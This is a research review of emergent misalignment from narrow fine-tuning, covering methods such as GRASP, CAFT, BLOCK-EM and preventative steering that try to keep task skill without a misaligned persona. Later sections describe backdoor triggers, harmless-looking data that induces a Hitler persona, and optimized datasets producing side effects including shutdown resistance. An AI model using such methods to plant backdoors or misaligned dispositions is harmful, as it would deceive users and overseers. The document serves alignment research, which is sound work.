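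Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code adapters offer some indirect evidence about the largest piece. Their rank-1 adapter, which can hold only one piece per matrix, learned the disposition but little of the skill, as one would expect if the largest piece encodes the persona. The theorem implies that their rank-64 adapter should contain the same large persona piece plus more of the task, but that adapter was much less misaligned.

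### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would apply both decompositions to one adapter. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model is the natural choice because its persona subspace is already available and fine-tuning on harmful advice makes it misaligned often enough to measure a reduction. The first step would be to measure the overlap ‖Pᵀu₁‖² for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This is the share of the largest piece's output direction that lies in the persona subspace, and it would average 0.23% for a random direction.

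The next step would be to compare edited versions of the adapter, with no retraining:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | Nothing |
| Largest piece removed | Subtract σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from each matrix's update, where σ₁ is its largest singular value |
| Persona subspace removed | Subtract P(PᵀΔW) from each writing matrix's update |
| Random control for the largest piece | Remove random directions from the adapter's own output space until the same share of its squared size is gone |
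| Random control for the subspace | Remove a random component of the same size as P(PᵀΔW) |
| Smaller adapter | Multiply the whole update by a constant, to match the size left after removing the largest piece |

The controls matter most for the largest piece. If that piece accounts for 60% of the adapter's squared size, removing it takes away most of what the adapter learned, so misalignment would probably fall whatever the piece represents. To match that removal in a rank-16 adapter, the random control would have to remove about ten of the sixteen output directions. The scaled-down adapter would keep every direction, at about 63% of the original strength.

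Each version would need an in-domain and an out-of-domain rate from judged answers. The two rates should not come from the same alignment score, but Nadaf used one score for both when projecting the subspace out during training. For risky financial advice, the in-domain rate could be how often the model recommends the same kind of investment as a held-out training answer. Repeating the tests on an adapter trained on good financial advice would show which effects are common to any fine-tune on the subject.

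If removing the largest piece lowered the out-of-domain rate much more than the controls did at the same in-domain rate, the adapter would have a separable persona part that can be found using the theorem. An overlap near chance would then explain why Nadaf's projection missed it. If both rates fell together, as they would in a uniformly weaker adapter, the largest piece would be a mixture of task and persona. Another split might still work, and the functional pullback would be the next one to test.

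## Whether training can teach the task without the disposition

Subtracting pieces from a finished adapter is a hard test of separability, because ordinary training does nothing to keep skill and disposition apart. Changing the training is an easier test. If a model then learns the task without the disposition, the skill doesn't require the disposition, even if ordinary fine-tuning mixes them.

To show that training taught the task without the disposition, researchers have to remove the intervention used during training before testing the model, because it may otherwise only be masking the disposition. They also need a task measure that doesn't fall simply because the model behaves better.

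### Why ordinary training favours the broad solution

In 2026, Soligo and colleagues reported that a model becomes generally misaligned more easily than it becomes misaligned on only one subject. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), they found that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Drake and Eberstadt describe the general solution as having lower loss. This makes sense if a narrow solution has to contain both the bad behaviour and a condition that confines it to, say, medicine. Training on a dataset of medical questions never penalizes a model for lacking that condition.

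Soligo and colleagues kept misalignment from spreading beyond the training task by penalizing drift from the original model (KL regularization). But when they trained the model a little more without the penalty, the misalignment spread again. So a model can apparently hold a solution limited to the task, but ordinary training moves it away from that solution.

The penalty applies to changes of every kind, so it can also limit how well the model learns the task. Kaczér and colleagues used it while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.0% to 0.4%, but the trained behaviour also fell, from 51.6% to 25.7%. On a harmless arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, accuracy was 30% after ordinary training and 0% after training with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance when the task was answering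 questions in Faroese. Researchers need an intervention aimed at the disposition to learn whether it can be separated from the skill.

### Blocking the persona in the activations

Casademunt and colleagues introduced such a method in 2025, under the name concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Later papers describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and search its activations for directions that may represent the unwanted concept. The search uses either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.
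2. Have a person interpret the directions and choose which to block.
3. Start again from the original model and project the chosen directions out of its activations throughout training.
4. Stop projecting and test the model.

While a direction is blocked, training can't lower the loss by moving activations along it and has to fit the data in some other way. Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT with PCA directions cut the misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

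Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, blocking only their single misalignment direction while they trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code. After training, 1.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control. Each condition had only one training run, and some misalignment remained. But the experiment meets both requirements, because the researchers lifted the block before testing and scored the security of the code separately from the alignment of the prose.

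Nadaf's result on harmful advice was much less encouraging. Blocking the persona subspace eliminated the misaligned answers, but it also reduced the task score, which he calls adherence, from 0.902 to zero. He had decided in advance to count a drop of more than 5 points as a failure.

The fall in adherence is hard to interpret because adherence and misalignment come from the same alignment score. If the model had learned from the data which investments to discuss and in what style, but gave prudent advice about them, it would have a high alignment score and zero adherence, as if it had learned nothing. A fine-tune on benign data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but that run had no misalignment to suppress, so Nadaf doesn't treat it as independent evidence that the model could still learn.

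The task may also be barely distinct from the disposition. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject is plausibly part of the general disposition. If so, a model could not learn to be one without acquiring some of that disposition.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide evidence against that conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then trained again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

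λ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activation in the model under training, z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 5 adds a penalty of 9λ and a fall to 1 adds none. The model can therefore keep using the feature as much as it did before.

Averaged over six training datasets, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Adherence to the trained task fell by only about 4% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Adherence meant answering held-out questions with the kind of incorrect advice or vulnerable code that the dataset teaches. Penalizing random features, or the features that changed most during fine-tuning, worked less well or not at all. A model can evidently learn to give bad advice on one subject with little of the broader misalignment.

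Those figures come from a single pass through the data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It disappeared again when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalized layer with the original model's. They searched that layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. Training had apparently reached the broad solution through these other features, as one would expect if that solution is the easier one.

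### Blocking one piece of the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues block part of the weight update instead of the activations. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), relies on their theorem that the largest piece of an adapter is the persona, so nobody has to label or interpret a direction:

1. Train an ordinary adapter.
2. For each matrix it changes, compute the output vector u and the input vector v of the largest piece of the update.
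3. Discard the adapter and start a new one from zero, keeping u and v fixed.
4. At every training step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.
5. Update the adapter with the projected gradient.

Let u and v both point along the first axis, and let g have the rows (5, 1) and (2, 3). GRASP sets the 5 to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged, so the model can still learn to produce u in response to other inputs, and to produce other outputs in response to v. Nadaf's gradient projection would set the whole first row to zero, because it blocks an output direction for every input. Projecting a direction out of the activations removes even more, since it also deletes what the original weights contribute along it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer the lighter intervention because the original model may need that direction for the task.

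The blocked piece could still leak back into the update, because the optimizer rescales gradients before applying them. The leak was small in a test on the medical model, where the size of the blocked piece relative to the whole update averaged 0.015 with GRASP and 0.718 with the ordinary adapter.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. As a comparison, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran the gradient projection with a labelled direction, computed from answers that a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so the last column shows how much of the increase from ordinary training each method kept:

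| Training | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Vulnerable code | Share of increase kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% | 100% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% | 83% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% | 88% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% | 99% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 86.2% | 86% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% | 97% |

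With the labelled direction, the second pass brought back most of the misalignment along with the rest of the skill, whereas a third pass with GRASP added skill without adding misalignment. This is strong evidence that the model can learn the skill separately from the misalignment, since the task score counts vulnerable programs and doesn't depend on how aligned the prose is.

But GRASP slows learning of the task, since ordinary training reached 93.9% in about two passes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also didn't run a control that blocked the second-largest piece, so it isn't clear that the largest one is special. When they counted incoherent answers too, the ordinary fine-tune's misalignment rate was 59.1%, while GRASP's was still 0.0%. Most of the ordinary fine-tune's low-scoring answers were therefore incoherent. GRASP may be blocking general damage, such as a habit of answering everything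 in code, as well as a persona.

The medical experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 20 answers to 4, while adherence stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Adherence measures how closely an answer follows the instruction that generated the training data, which asked for subtly harmful medical advice. Correctness can't measure skill at this task, because a model that had learned it perfectly would give wrong advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't compare these scores with the original model's, so it's unclear how much of the 2.28 comes from training.

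They also tried blocking the same directions in the activations during training. After this, 1.3% of answers were still misaligned, but adherence rose to 2.85. So blocking activations doesn't always destroy performance on a harmful-advice task, although it seemed to in Nadaf's experiment.

In Nadaf's experiments, gradient projection left misalignment almost unchanged and lowered adherence only from 0.902 to 0.819. This is probably because only about 0.3% of a finished update lies along the directions he chose, so blocking them hardly constrains training. The results also aren't cleanly comparable with those from his activation projection, because the gradient runs trained two kinds of matrix per layer and the activation runs trained seven.

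In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient in the persona subspace. The model reached 11.5% misalignment and 0.507 adherence, so updates confined to that subspace can produce both the narrow and the broad behaviour.

In his closest experiment to GRASP, he prevented a fine-tune from writing into the write core, a set of directions he had extracted from published adapters. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request, and its margin on that task fell from 9.3 to 3.5. Using directions from real updates therefore does not guarantee a clean separation. GRASP's success may depend on finding a separate piece for each matrix, or on the particular models and datasets.

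### Supplying the persona during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it. Suppose a dataset fits best when the activations move 3 units along the persona direction:

| During training | Supplied by steering | Learned by the weights | Left after steering stops |
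|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Steering towards the persona | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering away from the persona | −2 | 5 | 5 |

Pushing against a disposition during training can strengthen it. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Steering in random directions of the same size gave 15.5 to 19.4%, so the rise was specific to the persona.

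One direction doesn't account for the whole disposition, though. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest pieces of the update from medical training, and misalignment rose steadily as they kept more.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, applies the method to a harmless task, learning new facts without learning to make things up. A fact from after a model's training cutoff is like an invention in that the model had no basis for stating either. Training on such facts could teach the model those facts, or a general willingness to state things it doesn't know.

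The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts, each rewritten as 20 short conversations. The original model answered about 6% of questions about the facts correctly, because it could infer some of them. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Steering the fine-tuned model away from hallucination until its hallucination score returned to the original level reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering, applied during training, also kept hallucination at that level, but accuracy was 79%. It preserved 84% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 36% for steering after training. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge didn't fall.

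The difference between the two methods suggests that, after ordinary training, recalling the new facts depends partly on the same direction as hallucinating. Preventative steering seems to have led the model to learn most of the facts in a way that depends less on that direction. Different questions test recall and hallucination, so the two measurements aren't on the same scale. The post doesn't report a control with a random vector, so some of the benefit could come from adding any large vector during training.

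Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added an "evil" vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so steering that makes those attempts worse probably leaves few good ones to reward.

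### Full fine-tuning and adapter rank

Training an adapter instead of all the weights can also affect how often the model gives misaligned answers. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, a difference that held across four training runs of each. The two methods also moved the activations in opposite ways along the misalignment direction.

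Full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code. In copies of the model saved during training, the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67, while misalignment never exceeded 0.75%. The low final misalignment rate therefore doesn't come from a disposition that formed early and then faded.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested two simpler explanations for why full fine-tuning seems to avoid the persona. The first is that a fully fine-tuned model often answers in code, which could hide its disposition. Asking the model to reason in words first raised the share of prose from 26% to about 90%, but no more than 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned. The second is that full fine-tuning makes larger changes to the weights. Penalizing large changes reduced insecure code from 9.9% to zero and left misalignment at about 1% or less, so smaller changes did not bring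 the disposition back.

To test their idea that a small adapter uses the persona as a shortcut, they measured how the loss on insecure code changed as they steered the model towards the persona. Before training, steering lowered the loss with a slope of −0.52, compared with −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004. By then the model had learned to write insecure code in a way that steering towards the persona couldn't improve.

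If models learn the shortcut because adapter capacity is limited, misalignment should depend on the adapter's rank. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) reports a test of this at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization. The test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each rank. Cundy expected misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter can't learn much and a very large one can learn the task directly. Task loss fell steadily as rank increased, and misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

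Like Cundy, Drake and Eberstadt found less misalignment at the highest ranks they tested, but their results at the lowest ranks differ from Cundy's. In their general-purpose Qwen model, misalignment was highest at rank 1 and already low at rank 64, which is close to the rank where Cundy's results peaked. Cundy's rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, which limited capacity alone wouldn't explain. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their test on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the misalignment rate was about 2% or less at every rank.

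More capacity didn't prevent misalignment from harmful advice. After full fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter models had average misalignment rates of 21.7% for medicine, 13.9% for finance and 6.4% for extreme sports. The persona also remained more useful for fitting these datasets, with slope magnitudes of 0.150, 0.130 and 0.106, ranked in the same order as the misalignment rates. How openly harmful the data looked did not predict the rates, since raters found the sports advice the most harmful and it caused the least misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt propose that fitting bad advice brings a model close to general misalignment even without a shortcut. Which datasets cause misalignment also depends on the model. In the OpenAI study, full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o.

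### Conditions that favour separate learning

These experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell whether the task or the intervention decides the outcome. Kaczér and colleagues make this easier by comparing methods on four harmful datasets with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one judge. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on questions like the training data:

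| Training | Code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| 5% selected benign data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Preventative steering kept nearly all of the trained behaviour for code but only 17% of it for legal advice, 37% for security advice and 57% for medical advice. This is probably because giving knowingly bad advice expresses the unwanted trait directly, so an intervention against the trait also works against the task. Vulnerable code doesn't have to express the trait, because a well-meaning programmer can write it by mistake or for a course. New facts are closer to code, since stating a true fact doesn't require a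 habit of making things up.

The last row shows that a model can also learn to give bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with good answers into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Both figures in each cell come from the same alignment scale, as in Nadaf's experiment. A fall in both rates is therefore hard to interpret, but the shared scale can't explain why one rate fell and the other didn't.

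The added examples give the model evidence of where the bad behaviour should stop, which a narrow dataset lacks. They also resemble the general test questions, so they may teach good conduct on that kind of question and leave the disposition intact elsewhere. Each figure comes from a single training run.

With longer training, the separation broke down in BLOCK-EM and with the labelled direction, but it held through GRASP's three passes. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could often get a similar separation just by stopping training early, but they found this harder for medical advice.

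A model is most likely to learn the task without the disposition when an honest, careful model could also do the task, when the data include good behaviour on other subjects, and when training stops soon after the model has learned the task. Larger capacity helped in one family of models trained on insecure code, but it isn't a general remedy. Separation is hardest when the data contain harmful advice and no contrasting examples. BLOCK-EM and GRASP show that it is possible for a time in this case, but ordinary training has not produced it.

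## What out-of-context generalization shows about the narrow part

GRASP, BLOCK-EM and preventative steering are all meant to keep the narrow part of a fine-tune and leave out the rest, which assumes the fine-tune has a narrow part. But training could instead change a model's activations in the same way on every input, with visible effects only on certain questions. Such a fine-tune would look narrow in most tests, even though nothing in its weight update would be specific to the task.

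The most direct evidence on this comes from research on out-of-context generalization, which most papers call out-of-context reasoning. In this kind of generalization, a model acts on a conclusion that its training examples jointly imply, even though none of those examples is in the prompt.

### From invented chatbots to self-description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One said that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German. They then asked for Pangolin's reply to an ordinary English question, without mentioning German. When the training data only repeated each description word for word, accuracy was about zero. Accuracy rose when they trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better.

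In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can infer facts that no single training example states. They gave five cities code names such as City 50337 and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from each one to known cities at least 2,000 km away. Together, the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris. The fine-tuned model answered questions about the city's country and food correctly more often than a baseline did. Other models were trained only on the inputs and outputs of code-named functions, and could often define a function or compute its inverse, though they failed on some. GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the examples were in its prompt instead of its training data, so it probably infers the hidden fact during training rather than when it is asked.

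In January 2025, shortly before the insecure-code study, Betley and colleagues applied the idea to a model's own behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. In one setting, described by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a model learns to choose, for example, a large reward with a 50% chance over a smaller guaranteed one. The training data never label an option as risky, but the model later describes itself as risk-seeking. Models trained on insecure code also described their code as insecure.

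Choosing a gamble and describing oneself as a gambler seem to be different abilities. If training a model on one also changes the other, the weight update could contain a separate change for each or a single change that affects both.

### An adapter that adds one direction to every text

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the answer in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used four tasks from the earlier papers:

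| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices between two unlabelled options, always the risky one or always the safe one | Does the model describe itself correctly? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is in the prompt, safe choices otherwise | Does the model report that it has a trigger? |
| Locations | Distances and directions between a code-named city and other cities | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
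| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a code-named function | Can the model describe the function? |

They trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward parts of either one layer or all layers. Except on the backdoor task, the best single-layer adapter did at least as well on the test as the all-layer one. On Functions and Locations, the all-layer adapters hardly generalized, probably because they overfitted the training examples. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar for insecure code, where training with more capacity produced a narrower result.

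A single-layer adapter adds the vector ΔWx to its layer's output, where x is the input to the matrix that the adapter changes. Wang, Engels and colleagues computed this vector for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs. On the three tasks other than the backdoor, nearly every pair had a cosine close to 1 or −1. This means the adapter used essentially one direction across both texts, although it could have used 64.

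To see how this can happen, split the input into its average over all text, m, and whatever is particular to this input:

ΔWx = ΔWm + ΔW(x − m)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is much larger than the second, the adapter works like a steering vector. For example, suppose a rank-1 update b(a·x) has a·m = 10, and a·(x − m) ranges from −1 to 1. The adapter then adds between 9b and 11b to every text. If a·m is 0 instead, it adds between −b and b, depending on the input, but the cosines are still all 1 or −1. So the cosines show that the direction is nearly fixed, but not how much the amount added along it varies.

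In a second test, Wang, Engels and colleagues kept the amount constant. They extracted the adapter's main direction, scaled it to the average length the adapter had used, and added this fixed vector to the original model. In early layers, the vector came close to the adapter's accuracy on a function that computes 3x + 2, though it was less reliable. The researchers also trained vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these did as well as the adapters or better on all three tasks.

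Their explanation is that the original model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk or Tokyo, and uses that representation for many purposes. Training finds a vector that moves the activations towards the concept. A model trained to gamble then describes itself as a gambler because its choices and its self-description depend on the same representation. This is close to the view that fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, except that the concept can be anything the model represents, including a city or an arithmetic rule.

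It also makes self-description weaker evidence of self-knowledge. When Wang, Engels and colleagues looked up the words closest to a vector for safe behaviour, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering", "reductions" and "clarinet". Bozoukov and colleagues list a test question in which the model must say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that makes words about caution more likely could produce the right answer without the model knowing anything about its own choices.

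Bozoukov and colleagues extended the work to insecure code, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A rank-1 adapter in one layer made the model describe its code as insecure in 85% of answers, compared with 82% for a rank-32 adapter in every layer. A single trained vector reached 87%. The vectors for risk and insecure code were far from parallel, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. Applying one task's vector to the other task's questions produced the expected self-description in only 10 to 22% of answers. The model therefore seems to have no general direction for self-knowledge, or for recklessness across both gambling and bad code. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how often the original model gives these answers, so the vector may not have caused even the 10 to 22%.

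### Different vectors and a hidden condition

The obvious guess at the right vector for a code-named city is the model's activations on "London" minus its activations on "City 12345". Adding this difference in early layers works well, but the trained vectors hardly resembled it. When Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the training on one function with five random seeds, the five vectors also had low cosine similarity with one another. Many different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, which may be why misalignment returned through other features in BLOCK-EM.

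For Functions and Locations, Wang, Engels and colleagues also added the trained vectors only at the code name's tokens. These vectors are constant in that the code name always gets the same one, but they have no effect on a prompt that doesn't contain it. For risky and safe choices, they added the vector at the last token before the answer in every prompt.

The backdoor task gave the oddest result. The model made risky choices when the trigger was present and safe ones when it was not, and it was right on nearly 100% of new examples of the trained choices. Again, the same vector was added to every prompt, so it is not obvious how its effect could depend on the trigger.

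The likely answer involves attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. The last token produces a query q, each earlier token has a key k, and the last token takes more from tokens with a larger q·k. Adding a vector s to the last token's activation changes the score, if we ignore rescaling inside the layer, to

(q + Ws)·k = q·k + (Ws)·k

where W is the matrix that turns activations into queries. If Ws points along the trigger's key, the last token takes more information from the trigger, and that information happens to favour risk. Without the trigger, there is nothing of this kind to collect. In support of this, the backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's queries in all layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

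A fine-tune can behave narrowly without a narrow part in its weight update. The condition that makes the behaviour narrow comes from the original model's attention, and the fine-tune only relies on it. However, the task failed as a case of out-of-context generalization, because neither the vectors nor the adapters led the model to report its trigger. Both did worse than the original model on questions about the trigger. Because the adapters failed too, the result can't show whether a fixed vector is too simple for this kind of self-report.

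### Training topics that show up in unrelated text

A fixed vector might be specific to these small tasks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for one in 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models, including some trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They ran each fine-tune and its original model on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then steered the fine-tune with this average difference.

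The steered models wrote about their training topic. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks. A GPT-5 agent that was given such results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

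The vector's contribution to the task matters more for separating skill from persona change. In three small models trained on documents with false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. The difference vector therefore helps with the task but can worsen predictions elsewhere, so it is part skill and part side effect.

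Minder and colleagues interpret the fixed vector as a sign of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no such trace. The vector may therefore come from uniform training data, and conclusions from narrow fine-tunes may not apply to ordinary ones.

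### Harmless facts that change the model's identity

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported larger effects from harmless data in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. Their datasets covered German cities and Israeli dishes, as well as the outdated bird names that led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets in Betley and colleagues' work, with effects including personas from other eras and a pro-Israel slant.

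The best-known dataset consists of answers that are individually harmless but together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model for its name, parents' names, birthplace and doctor's name. It identified itself as Hitler and also gave extreme answers on tests of misalignment.

The persona view can explain the model's behavior even though this training data contains no bad advice or sabotage that would suggest a malicious author. The facts fit one person, and the model takes on that person's identity and opinions. Explanations based on damage to the model fit less well, because GPT-4.1 scored 95% on a school mathematics test after Graham and colleagues trained it on the biography, compared with 94% before.

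But the same fine-tuned model does not behave like a coherent Hitler character. When asked who it is, it often says something like the chancellor of Germany, but it is equally likely to name Hitler when the user asks "Who am I?" A character with a stable identity wouldn't confuse itself with the person it is talking to. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model brings up Hitler and the Nazis in any context. A fixed vector towards the concept would have this effect, much as the financial model turned a joke into a stock pitch. The researchers did not look inside the model, so the vector explanation remains a conjecture.

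Some of these effects don't need fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that harmless facts in the prompt can give Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B a new persona, such as the Terminator or a US president. This suggests that the models can already infer an identity from scattered facts before any fine-tuning. Prompting with examples fails for the bird names, the German cities and the Israeli dishes, so fine-tuning on those datasets apparently has an effect that prompting doesn't.

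Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Terry expected the southern model to take on a conservative persona and the coastal model a liberal one, but got a different result.

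Both models changed their political answers in similar ways. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both fine-tunes often chose 0. Both also supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did. Since the two datasets differ only in the teams, a change that both models share can't come from a regional persona. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions, which the original model avoids, or may have become less coherent. Without the second model, a shift on ICE or guns could easily have been mistaken for a persona.

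It is also hard to say how common such effects are. Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets with surprising side effects and collected 6,575 of them across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. They optimized the datasets against a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, yet many also worked on larger models and other model families. Because most of these datasets came from an algorithm searching for such effects, their number is little evidence of the risk from data that nobody has optimized.

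### Fixed vectors that improve mathematics

Work on mathematical reasoning shows that a fixed vector does not always indicate a persona, so finding one in an adapter is not enough to identify the persona part. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream on every input. This bias-only training uses about 131,000 trainable numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

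They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer in the required format. The accuracies below are for training and testing on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
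| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

On GSM8K, the vectors recovered between 88 and 100% of the gain from training all the weights. An adapter closed most of the remaining gap for three of the four models, probably because it can vary what it adds from one input to the next. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the vectors did worse than full training in three of the models and better in the fourth.

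The gains in the first and third rows are less impressive than they look, because a model that starts at about 1% is probably failing to put its answers in the required format, which is easy to fix. The instruction-tuned Llama started at 66%, so its 21-point gain is better evidence that the vectors improve mathematical ability.

Even then, the vectors may mainly get the model to use a skill it already has. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step" and the last-layer vector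 helped less. Vectors in earlier layers work differently, and no single layer's vector matched the full set.

One could call this a disposition to start a worked solution, and it also raises the score on the trained task, which is how researchers measure skill. The line between skill and disposition is therefore less clear than the split requires. When a model already has an ability but rarely uses it, training the skill may be the same as training a disposition to use it.

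### What this means for splitting a fine-tune

If an adapter adds nearly the same vector to every input, it has no narrow part to keep. Weakening the vector would weaken both the trained behaviour and its side effects. Such an adapter would also tend to have one dominant singular piece, which is what Gilligan-Lee and colleagues predict for a persona. This would be so even if the vector represents only the topic of finance or the habit of opening with "To".

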